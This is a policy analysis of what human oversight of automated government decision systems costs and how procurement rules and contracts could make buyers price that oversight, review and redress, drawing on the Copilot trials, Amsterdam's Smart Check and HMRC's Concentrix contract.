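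The child protection trial suggests that some reviewers do their job well, which is a good argument against the claim that people can't improve on algorithms. It doesn't justify a policy that merely requires a person to be present, because the child protection workers had a real decision to make and could act on what they knew. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability, but it holds that carefully structured oversight can be effective.

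The researchers in The Parliament Magazine accept that oversight often fails and want the EU's AI Act to require tests of whether it works. Green's proposal is similar. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. He and his critics mainly disagree about how often the evidence would be favourable. If reviewers fail because they have three minutes per case and no access to the file, more money would help. If they fail because people generally struggle to notice a machine's mistakes, it would help much less. An experiment that varied the minutes allowed for each case could distinguish between the two explanations, and would also show a department how much difference an extra minute makes.

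Green's argument implies that a business case should estimate the cost of reviewers separately from the errors they prevent. A department that budgets for review and assumes reviewers will catch every wrong flag has counted the oversight costs correctly but left out most of the redress costs.

### Amsterdam's decision to stop

Amsterdam came close to doing what Green recommends. The city developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to flag welfare applications that might contain fraud or errors for officials to investigate. In a joint investigation in 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw put the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for work by the consultancy Deloitte.

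The model used 15 characteristics, including applicants' assets and whether they had claimed before. Its designers left out gender and nationality, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The city adjusted the weights in the training data to correct this. It then ran a three-month pilot in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications.

In live use, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also not clearly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and it would have increased the number of investigations. The city ended the project in November 2023.

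Smart Check's bias was harmful even though a person would have investigated every application it flagged, because the investigation is itself a burden on applicants. The home visits in the Dutch student-grant checks were also a burden. Amsterdam noticed Smart Check's bias because it counted wrong flags by group during the pilot.

The €535,000, about €330 for each application in the pilot, bought no working system, and an accountant could reasonably call it a loss. It is also less than 0.5% of the €141 million that the Dutch government has set aside to compensate students. Nobody knows whether a full rollout of Smart Check would have led to compensation on that scale. If the chance had been even 1%, the expected cost would have been €1.4 million, well above the €535,000 spent. The city also had to be willing to stop after spending the money, which is harder to budget for.

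### How much time do office assistants save?

Smart Check was meant to choose cases for staff to investigate. AI office assistants produce drafts and summaries, so the employee doing the task usually checks the result too. Trials of these tools can easily give a general estimate of time saved without showing how much time was spent on checking.

From October to December 2024, twelve British public bodies gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses, in which users picked one of several time ranges, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the middle of each range and counted anything over an hour as 60 minutes. If the respondents'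 estimates are right, the average across all 20,000 staff was at least about 9 minutes. This lower limit assumes that everyone who didn't respond saved nothing, which is too pessimistic because around 80% of licence holders were using the tool.

The survey asked for a single estimate of time saved, and the Government Digital Service did not separately deduct time spent checking or correcting the output. Some respondents probably subtracted that time themselves, while others may have considered only how quickly the first draft appeared.

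The Department for Business and Trade used a more detailed method in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and analysed 300 diaries covering 1,424 tasks. For each task, people recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The department counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

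These deductions cut the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and for editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Making images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Multiplying the average for each kind of task by the number of tasks gives a total saving of roughly 55 minutes per person per working day before the deductions and 25 minutes after them. The method may deduct slightly too much, because a task that someone does only because Copilot makes it possible can still be useful.

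The department didn't subtract checking time separately, so checking would reduce the saving only if people included it in their total time for the task. It asked whether people had checked the output and whether this took more or less time than checking their usual work. Checking took less time than usual for 51% of emails but more for 30% of slide presentations. Some users said they didn't check everything, especially output they weren't going to share.

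Researchers also watched 11 people do set tasks, with or without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes for people without it. They also made slides almost 8 minutes faster, but averaged 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while people without Copilot scored 5. Correcting the slides would have taken some of the time saved, and perhaps more than was saved. Each group had only two or three people, so the scores are only an illustration, but they show why evaluators should include the time spent correcting the work.

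The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, though it had collected little data on this. The finding fits the National Audit Office's view that such gains have yet to produce substantial savings.

Two newer trials compared users with other staff. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without licences. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users' own estimates were higher, and would have averaged about 37 minutes by the Government Digital Service's method. The questions weren't identical, but it appears that asking people how much time a tool saves them can roughly double the estimate.

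Even 19 minutes may be too high, because the department gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis and relied on self-reported data. HMRC reduced the first problem by allocating 3,000 licences at random. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about 60 minutes a week per participant, or 12 minutes a day, adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered HMRC's survey.

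| Trial | Comparison | Saving per day | Checking time subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government (Government Digital Service) | None; users estimated the saving | 26 minutes | No separate deduction |
| Department for Business and Trade | Users' estimates of the time without Copilot | About 25 minutes, calculated from its averages | Asked about, but no separate deduction |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 2,535 staff without licences | 19 minutes | No separate deduction in its summary of results |
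| HMRC (Collab365 Spaces) | Randomly allocated licences | About 12 minutes | No deduction mentioned |

Trials with better comparisons found smaller savings, although the trials also differed in their staff, tasks and questions. Checking time matters more when the saving is small. If users forgot to count 10 minutes of checking a day, including it would reduce a saving of 26 minutes to 16 and a saving of 12 minutes to 2.

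*HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that HMRC planned 32,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot with projected savings of two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each, or close to an hour per working week, which is consistent with the more cautious trial. HMRC also requires 90 minutes of training before anyone gets a licence. For 50,000 people, that is 75,000 hours, or less than 4% of the projected saving for a single year.

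Software developers reported larger gains. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) describes a trial of coding assistants with more than 1,000 technical staff. The trial's evaluators acknowledged that overlapping answers and optimism might have inflated the 56-minute figure.

All these tools have improved since the trials began, so current versions may save more time and need fewer corrections. But a meeting summary is much easier to check than a benefit decision, because the person checking it was often at the meeting. A department therefore can't use the trials to decide how many minutes to allow for reviewing a flagged claim, and would have to time its own reviewers.

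### The cost of each error caught

Once a department knows how long a review takes and how many errors its reviewers catch, it can work out what it pays for each error they find:

cost per error caught = cost of a review ÷ (share of cases that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers catch)

Suppose reviewing a case costs £40 and one case in 20 is wrong. If reviewers catch every error, they read 20 cases for each one they find, at a cost of £800. If they catch only half, they read 40 cases for each one they find, at a cost of £1,600.

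In the earlier worked example, where 40% of flags were wrong, each error caught cost £200, less than the £300 needed to put it right later. If reviewers catch half the errors and each missed error still costs £300 to fix, checking every case saves the department money only when more than about 27% of cases are wrong. The error rate in HMRC's child benefit matches was well above that, but for a system that is wrong once in 20 times, checking every case would cost more than it saves.

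A department that counts only its own spending would therefore stop checking the more accurate system. But the £300 excludes the harm to the claimant. If a wrongly stopped benefit leads to debt, eviction or illness, £1,600 may be a fair price for preventing the error. Review can also pay for itself by making a large failure less likely. In the worked example, reviewing all 20,000 cases for £800,000 would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of the £300 million failure by 0.27 percentage points.

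More accurate models make errors rarer, and each one then costs more to find:

| Share of cases that are wrong | Errors in 20,000 cases | Cost per error if reviewers catch all | Cost per error if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,000 | £800 | £1,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | £4,000 | £8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | £40,000 | £80,000 |

Reviewing everything costs £800,000 in every row. The cost per error rises because there are fewer errors, which is mostly good news. A system that is wrong once in 100 times makes 200 mistakes with no review, while one that is wrong once in 20 times still leaves 500 after reviewers have caught half. If the department has to choose, it should usually pay for the better model before more reviewers.

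The calculation so far also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly overturned one in every 100, they would fix 500 errors and create 190 with the less accurate system, which is still a clear improvement. With the more accurate system, they would fix 100 errors and create 198, so the department would spend £800,000 a year and end up with 98 more errors. Reviewers may also find it harder to stay alert when nearly everything they read is correct, which would lower the share of errors they catch.

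Checking a random sample is cheaper and can still reveal a widespread fault. If a new fault affects 1% of cases and reviewers spot it half the time, they have a 95% chance of catching it at least once in a sample of about 600 cases. At £40 a case, checking the sample costs £24,000. But this does little for people whose cases fall outside the sample until the department traces the fault and corrects every case it affected.

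The department could protect more of them by concentrating reviews where mistakes are most likely. Suppose a system is wrong once in 100 times, but half its errors fall among the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence scores. Within that tenth, one case in 20 is wrong, so the cost per error caught drops back to £800 or £1,600. The method works only if low confidence scores are a good guide to mistakes. When an employer files the same wages twice, the software may give a high confidence score to the finding that the claimant has undeclared income, because its records agree with each other. The department would still need the random sample to find such errors.

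## What procurement rules for high-stakes AI require

The law may require more checking than the level that would be cheapest. A government can order its departments to oversee an AI system without requiring anyone to estimate what that will cost, and even a department that estimates the cost accurately may not receive the money. Most current rules on government AI require oversight. Some also require officials to estimate the cost of a system and its upkeep, but none guarantees money for reviewers or appeals.

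### What American agencies must do

The main rules for US federal agencies are in two April 2025 memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The one on using AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services. Uses presumed to be high-impact include deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, detecting fraud against government services and setting penalties in benefit cases. A system still counts as high-impact if a person oversees the decision.

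Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these measures, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

The duty to estimate costs is weaker. Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must complete an impact assessment that includes a summary of "direct costs associated and expected savings, if any". Vought doesn't define direct costs. An agency could reasonably include the software, reviewers and monitoring but leave out appeals and the chance of a large failure. In the earlier worked example, leaving those out would raise the return from 1.8:1 to 4.1:1. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system has to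 look for gaps in the assessment, and may notice the missing costs. But the assessment only has to be finished before deployment, so the agency may already have signed the contract.

Vought tells agencies to "allocate appropriate resources" and has their chief AI officers advise on what they need, but he sets no minimum budget or number of reviewers. An agency that can't pay for oversight should in theory stop using the system, but it could instead give each reviewer more cases, because Vought doesn't specify how long a suitable review should take.

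An IT official at the Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Inspectors general have found both the department and the IRS behind on the required work, but it is unclear whether either had estimated its cost.

### How a system can fall outside the American rules

Vought's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. These duties would therefore not cover Robodebt's averaging formula, and probably not HMRC's matching of travel records, although both systems took money from people entitled to it.

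Small, short pilots are also exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, though agencies should follow the practices where they can. Even a pilot can do harm, as HMRC's pilot did to eligible families.

For systems in full use, the chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency short of staff could argue that reviewing every case would halt its work, though high cost alone is not a ground for a waiver. The agency would have to renew the waiver every year and publish a summary of its reasons.

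Agencies also have some freedom to decide what counts as high-impact. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't qualify. Vought's list includes pre-employment screening, but only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The two positions are compatible if managers make their own judgments about applicants and treat the AI as a minor input. If managers mostly follow its ranking, the system should count as high-impact. An agency would have to monitor hiring decisions to find out which is happening, but deciding that the system isn't high-impact exempts the agency from the duty to monitor.

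### What American contracts must include

The second memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers purchases. Since the end of September 2025, it has applied to new tenders and to existing contracts when agencies extend them. Contracts must allow the agency to evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter, and suppliers must provide the necessary access and time. An agency that runs its own tests must use data that resemble real cases and that the supplier can't see. For a system that checks benefit claims, experienced staff would have to work out the right answer to each test case, so the agency would start paying for oversight before the system went live.

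Contracts must also protect agencies from becoming dependent on one supplier, and Vought lists transparent pricing as one way to do this. Transparent pricing helps an agency predict the supplier's charges, but not the wages of the agency's own reviewers.

The provision closest to a whole-life appraisal applies after the agency has signed the contract. Agencies "should, to the extent practicable" periodically review a system's value, considering its effectiveness, risks, and operating and maintenance costs. Vought also advises them to decide what would make them stop using it, such as a rise in costs. An agency that did both would have good reason to record what its reviews and appeals cost. But this is only advice, and it doesn't mention the cost of redress.

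The General Services Administration (GSA) introduced stronger contract terms for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend it at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says these terms override conflicting terms in the supplier's agreements. The GSA terms don't cover a fraud-scoring model that uses other kinds of machine learning.

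The new terms give agencies rights that cost money to use. For example, an agency that suspends a model that drafts benefit decisions needs staff who can write the decisions themselves. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the supplier would pay at most $1 million, even if removing the system cost $3 million. The UK government's risk toolkit lists shifting liability to a third party as one way to treat a risk, but a business case should count only the liability the supplier has accepted.

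### European duties and their postponement

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including public authorities' use of it to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Like the American memorandum, the Act doesn't cover software that follows only rules written by people.

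The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time to review each case, but the Act leaves organisations free to decide how to use their resources. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. This assessment identifies much of the work that a business case should budget for, but the Act doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost.

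These duties don't apply yet, so it is too early for evidence of compliance. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the duties take effect. EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, and requires safeguards where it allows them.

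The EU's procurement rules come closer to requiring an estimate. Directive 2014/24/EU, which still applies while the European Commission works on a revision, allows buyers to compare tenders by life-cycle cost, including purchase, use, maintenance and disposal. A buyer could reasonably count reviewers' time as a cost of use. But life-cycle costing is optional. The only wider harms the directive lists are environmental, so a buyer can include the carbon emissions from a supplier's servers more easily than the distress of a claimant whose benefit stops by mistake.

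Buyers can also use the EU's voluntary model clauses for AI contracts, which come in a version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it. The clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so they don't settle who pays for oversight.

Buyers may still fail to write these duties into their tenders. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) argues that principles such as human oversight rarely become explicit requirements, which leaves suppliers to decide how staff will interact with the system. It suggests, for example, requiring that staff can override every recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. Bidders would then have to include those features in their prices,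 but the buyer would still have to work out how many staff it needs to use the override. Abbasi and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and have no tender data of their own, so it is unclear how often buyers leave these requirements out.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 has no special rules for AI. Public bodies must have regard to value for money and choose the most advantageous tender, but the Act doesn't require them to estimate the cost of oversight. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, they must set at least three performance indicators and publish how the supplier does against them. For a fraud-detection tool, one indicator could be the share of its flags that are wrong, but a £3 million contract would fall below the threshold.

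Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers rule-based systems as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a scheme like Robodebt. Before using a system, a federal department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a backup plan in case the system is unavailable. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision. These duties create oversight and redress costs, but the directive doesn't require departments to estimate them or set money aside.

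In Australia, the second version of the government's AI policy took effect in December 2025 and introduces its requirements in stages. Agencies must make someone accountable for each significant use of AI and assess its impact. The government also publishes optional model contract clauses. The duty to consider cost comes from the general procurement rules, which require officials to consider whole-of-life costs when judging value for money. The examples in those rules include maintenance and licensing, so an official could follow them and still leave out the cost of people checking the AI's output.

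A public body in any country can also adopt IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association. It sets out a process for buying AI and automated decision systems, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. A government could make the standard compulsory for its own departments, but would still have to fund the work this involves.

### How built-in and nearly free tools avoid a fresh assessment

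Vought's purchasing rules exclude AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as the spelling correction in a word processor. To apply the exclusion, an agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The rules would probably cover a word processor that people use mainly for its AI.

This exclusion makes sense for a spelling checker, but a supplier can add more powerful features later. Suppose an agency's office software gains a tool that summarises claimants' medical files. The agency hasn't bought a new product, so the purchasing rules may not require it to test the tool or review its value. Vought advises agencies to consider requiring suppliers to notify them of new AI features, but only in contracts that the purchasing rules already cover. His separate rules on using AI would still apply if the summaries became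 a principal basis for decisions, but the agency would have to notice that change to follow them.

The General Services Administration's June 2026 draft terms exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. But the final terms cover document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. They give agencies more control over the supplier, but don't require a new estimate of what the tool will cost to use and check.

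A very low price can also discourage officials from estimating the full cost. Google has been charging each US agency 47 cents for a year of its Gemini AI tools, as Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The offer came from OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates discounts for the whole federal government. Google extended it to 28 February 2027 after it expired on 15 November 2026.

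An official may see nothing worth appraising in a 47-cent AI order. But if 10,000 employees each spend ten minutes a week checking what the AI writes, and their time costs $50 an hour, the checking costs about $3.8 million over 46 working weeks. The low price also reduces what the supplier would owe if GSA's new terms applied, since 25% of a 47-cent order is about 12 cents.

Introductory prices also end. Anthropic offered agencies its Claude models for $1 per user until October 2026, when it switched to a 40% discount on usage charges, with no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies were struggling with their dependence on promotional prices. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already moved from a flat fee to usage charges in September.

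At $1 per user, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $10,000. If each user then consumed $10 of AI a month at list prices, the agency would pay $720,000 a year after the discount. Wilkinson cites the research firm Forrester's warning that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. By the time the first large bill arrives, the agency may have trained its staff and changed how they work, which makes the tool expensive to give up.

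In September, GSA said that OneGov had saved $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 each. If GSA measured the saving against list prices, it is real only for agencies that would have paid those prices. Vought had listed exclusive discounts among the practices that can concentrate an agency's spending on one supplier.

A cheap first year can still be a useful trial if the agency records how much people use the tool, how long they spend checking its output and what they have to correct. The agency could then appraise the tool at full price before renewing. Renewal is a good time to do this because Vought's purchasing rules apply when an agency extends a contract.

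Under the EU directive, public buyers must ask a supplier to explain a price that seems abnormally low, and may reject the tender if the explanation is unsatisfactory. In *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that buyers cannot automatically reject even a bid of €0 and must first ask the supplier to explain it. The UK Act also lets buyers disregard an abnormally low tender once the supplier has had a chance to justify it. Under these rules, buyers check whether the supplier can do the work at that price. A large technology company may have a convincing explanation, such as wanting to attract customers, and the buyer can accept it without estimating its own costs.

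The table compares what each set of rules requires.

| Rules | Carry out oversight | Estimate its cost | Fund it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum on using AI | Required for high-impact AI | Summary of direct costs and expected savings required | General duty to allocate resources |
| US memorandum on buying AI | Required, with regular testing rights in contracts | Periodic review of operating and maintenance costs advised | No set budget |
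| GSA terms for language models | Government may test and suspend models | No duty | No set budget |
| EU AI Act | Required for listed high-risk uses from December 2027 | No duty | "Necessary support" for overseers, but no set budget |
| EU procurement directive | No AI-specific duty | Life-cycle costing optional | No duty |
| EU model clauses | Binding on the supplier if the buyer adopts them | No duty | Payment left to the main contract |
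| UK Procurement Act | No AI-specific duty | No specific duty | No duty |
| Canada's directive | Required, and stricter at higher impact levels | No duty | No set budget |
| Australia's AI policy and procurement rules | Accountable owner and impact assessment, introduced in stages | Whole-of-life costs must be considered | No set budget |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary | No duty |

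## Ways to make buyers price oversight and failure

Under current rules, many agencies must oversee high-stakes AI, but they can choose a system without estimating what the oversight will cost. A government could change how its agencies compare bids, require them to set money aside, or make suppliers pay for some of the mistakes. Few of these measures have a track record with AI, so most of the practical evidence comes from older contracts for checking tax credits and medical bills.

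### Comparing bids by their full cost

The simplest change is to require every business case and tender comparison to list the costs of oversight, redress and failure on separate lines. An official who wanted to ignore one of these costs would then have to enter a zero, which others could question.

Suppose an agency wants software that flags benefit claims for review, and two suppliers offer products that would find the same overpayments. Over the life of the contract, bid A costs £10 million and bid B costs £14 million. The agency gives both suppliers the same few thousand closed cases, whose correct outcomes only the agency knows. It counts the wrong flags and times its staff as they review the results. The software in bid A produces more wrong flags and gives no reasons for them, so each flag takes longer to check.

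| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £10m | £14m |
| Monitoring and review by the agency | £6m | £2m |
| Expected redress | £5m | £2m |
| Total | £21m | £18m |

Bid A looked £4 million cheaper but is £3 million more expensive once monitoring and redress are counted. The estimates can be fairly rough without changing the result. Bid A would win only if the true costs of monitoring and redress were less than 57% of the estimates for both bids, or if bid B's estimated £4 million turned out to be more than £7 million.

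The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public procurement, comes close to this approach in *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*. It advises buyers to plan for continuing maintenance and to put incident response and rollback (returning to an earlier version) in the contract. A buyer could ask for a price for each. Writing oversight into the tender as verifiable requirements, as Abbasi and colleagues suggest, would help.

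*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes contract clauses that would require the supplier, as a condition of purchase, to provide records with each release, make its evaluations reproducible and update the tests after an incident. The clauses are templates for discussion, and an agency would need staff who could use the evidence. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, warns that technical complexity and restricted access often make audit rights unusable.

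People can also invent the figures, even when they are on separate lines. Suppliers know the most about their products' errors, but they have the most to gain from low estimates. An official who prefers bid A could enter £1 million for redress instead of £5 million, and bid A would win by £1 million. Someone outside the project should therefore run the test and keep the results with the tender records.

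### Basing the risk allowance on past projects

The totals above leave out the chance of a large failure. A finance ministry could estimate it by looking up how often similar systems failed and what the failures cost, instead of asking the project team to imagine a probability. Bent Flyvbjerg, whose team collected the data on IT overruns, has long advocated this method, known as reference class forecasting. Since 2004, Britain's transport department has used past overruns to adjust the estimates for new roads and railways.

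Suppose three of 30 comparable systems had a large failure, at an average cost of £20 million. The allowance for a new system is then 10% of £20 million, or £2 million. But with so few systems, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, which would put the allowance between £0.4 million and £5.3 million. Even a range this wide may be enough for a decision. In the tender, bid B would lose only if its allowance were more than £3 million higher than bid A's.

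A team can still manipulate the result by choosing which systems count as comparable, for example by dismissing the worst failure as a special case. The finance ministry should choose the comparison group, and to do so it would need a list of all comparable systems, not just the well-known failures.

### Reserving money for review and redress

An agency can estimate the costs of oversight and failure accurately and still not fund them. If the agency chose bid B, the finance ministry could reserve the £4 million for monitoring, review, corrections and compensation, and hold any unspent money until most appeals had finished.

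Hospitals in England already have a similar arrangement for clinical negligence. NHS trusts pay into a shared scheme that covers the claims, and each trust's contribution partly reflects its own record. A scheme for automated systems could charge departments more for riskier software, so the cost would appear in their budgets even in years without a failure.

Without a reserve, the staff have to come from other work. In 2014 HMRC hired Concentrix to look for error and fraud in tax credits. Concentrix used data matching to choose cases, and its staff decided them. When the work went badly in 2016, HMRC took back 181,000 unfinished cases and moved an average of 670 staff from its own checks to clear them. HMRC estimated that moving these staff cost it up to £30 million in lost savings, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017).

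A reserve that sits unused while the system works well is tempting to spend on other things. The finance ministry could require its own approval for any transfer. It should also take back any money left at the end, because a department that could keep it would gain by refusing claims.

Charging a department for appeals would also put the cost of redress in its budget. Royston (2012) complained in *Making the polluter pay* that judges couldn't impose costs on a government litigant that often lost and rarely attended hearings. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Polluter pays* describes a later proposal for public bodies to pay the tribunal service a fee covering the cost of arranging each appeal.

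The department would pay the same fee whether it won or lost, so fighting appeals harder wouldn't reduce what it paid. Better decisions would, but so would discouraging people from appealing. The panel behind the idea set up a working group in 2019, then paused the project during the pandemic.

### Holding back the rollout until reviewers are in post

A finance ministry could also withhold the money for a rollout until the department has hired and trained its reviewers. The condition would have to specify the skills reviewers need. HMRC had staff for its child benefit checks in 2025, but they were too inexperienced to do the employment check that had protected claimants in the pilot.

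Limiting the number of cases is more flexible than delaying the whole launch. If a review takes an hour and each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, 20,000 annual flags require about 14 reviewers. A department with only seven could start with about 10,000 flags.

Such a limit might have contained the damage at Concentrix, which opened 324,000 investigations into tax credit renewals in 2016. Between May and July it closed about 6,200 cases a week, instead of the planned 30,000. By mid-July it had 300,000 open cases, which would have taken 48 weeks to close at that pace. HMRC had approved a staffing plan, but the contract set no minimum number of call-centre staff. Concentrix planned for a peak of 189 but reached 146. HMRC didn't stop sending new cases until 7 September, by which time tens of thousands of calls had gone unanswered.

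Staffing can also change after launch. HMRC cut its own team on the contract from 120 to 42 between August 2015 and September 2016. Some of the cuts were reasonable, since the IT specialists had finished their work and HMRC had planned for the largest group to leave. But anyone who checked staffing only at launch would have learned little about supervision a year later.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US health insurance programme for older people, hires private firms called recovery auditors to find incorrect payments to hospitals and doctors. Under its *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025), CMS can stop a firm's recovery work in a region until its customer service improves. The firms also need approval before they use AI.

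### Indemnities, insurance and bonds

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to pay for certain losses. If the supplier behind bid A offers to cover up to £1 million of redress, the agency's total falls from £21 million to £20 million, which is still more than bid B. If the supplier covers all £5 million and raises its price by the same amount, the total stays at £21 million. If it also charges a 20% margin on that £5 million for taking on the risk, the total rises to £22 million.

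An indemnity can therefore make a bid more expensive. It makes most sense for faults the supplier can prevent, such as an untested update, because it gives the supplier a reason to prevent them. It makes little sense for a department's own mistakes, such as stopping payments without contacting anyone, because a government can usually bear those risks more cheaply than a company, and a small company asked to cover them may not bid.

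Liability caps limit what the buyer can recover. If bid B's supplier capped its liability at its £14 million price, the buyer could recover less than 5% of the cost of a £300 million failure. Indiana's dispute with IBM shows that a buyer may also need a decade in court to collect. HMRC avoided a formal breach claim against Concentrix partly because it expected long litigation.

Insurance provides a risk estimate from a third party with its own money at stake. If an insurer charges £500,000 a year for £20 million of cover, and a third of the premium pays for its costs and profit, it expects to pay out about £333,000 a year. That implies about a 1.7% chance of a claim each year, if every claim is for the full amount. The agency can compare this with its own estimate. But insurers have few past AI failures to learn from, so their figure may also be largely guesswork, and a policy may exclude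 the most worrying losses.

A bond is a guarantee from a bank or insurer to pay the buyer if the supplier doesn't do what it promised. American law requires bonds for larger federal construction projects, where it is fairly easy to tell whether the builder has finished. Software can meet every term of its contract and still wrongly stop thousands of payments, in which case the bond would pay nothing. To make a bond useful, the buyer would need to put a maximum error rate in the contract.

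### Payment that falls when decisions are reversed

An agency could also reduce the supplier's fee for each wrong decision above the number promised in its bid. At the £300 per correction used earlier, the redress estimates imply about 16,700 wrong decisions for bid A and 6,700 for bid B. If the agency deducted £300 for each extra wrong decision, a supplier that promised no more than 6,700 to win the contract and then made 16,700 would lose £3 million. This would discourage bidders from making unrealistic promises.

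Deductions are less effective when the supplier earns a share of the savings, because every refusal then earns it money unless the decision is overturned. HMRC initially paid Concentrix 3.9% of the savings and nothing for overturned decisions. It also cut the commission in proportion to the errors in a monthly sample. Concentrix met only 104 of 242 monthly targets in the first 11 months. It was also earning less than it had expected and questioned whether to continue. HMRC then raised the commission to 11% and added penalties for poor service.

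When the contract ended early, HMRC let Concentrix keep £6.9 million for decisions that reviewers had overturned, about a fifth of everything it paid the company. HMRC could also have charged Concentrix £240 for each case it had to redo because the company hadn't followed its guidance, but it didn't. Concentrix still reported a loss of £20.5 million. A supplier that is losing money has little to spend on better service, so a penalty can make the next month's work worse.

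Concentrix also handled the first review of its own decisions, which gave its staff a financial reason to reject challenges. Claimants won about 85% of the 42,000 completed reviews, although HMRC staff took over some of this work in September 2016. This suggests that the incentive didn't dominate the reviews, but the figure leaves out people who gave up before asking for one. Public Finance's *PAC slams HMRC for ‘catastrophic’ tax credits contract* reports that HMRC later accepted that payment by results was "wholly wrong" for this type of service.

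CMS has spent years correcting similar flaws in its payments to recovery auditors, who also earn a share of what they recover. According to AAPC's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*, auditors in the original trial had to return their fee if they lost at the first stage of appeal, but kept it if they lost later. They now have to return it if they lose at any stage. Under CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017), they also receive it only after the second stage is over. Auditors whose accuracy falls below 95% face limits on how many records they can request.

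CMS keeps contracts open for 18 months after they end so that it can recover fees for decisions overturned in that time. That would be long enough for many individual appeals, but not for a dispute like Robodebt.

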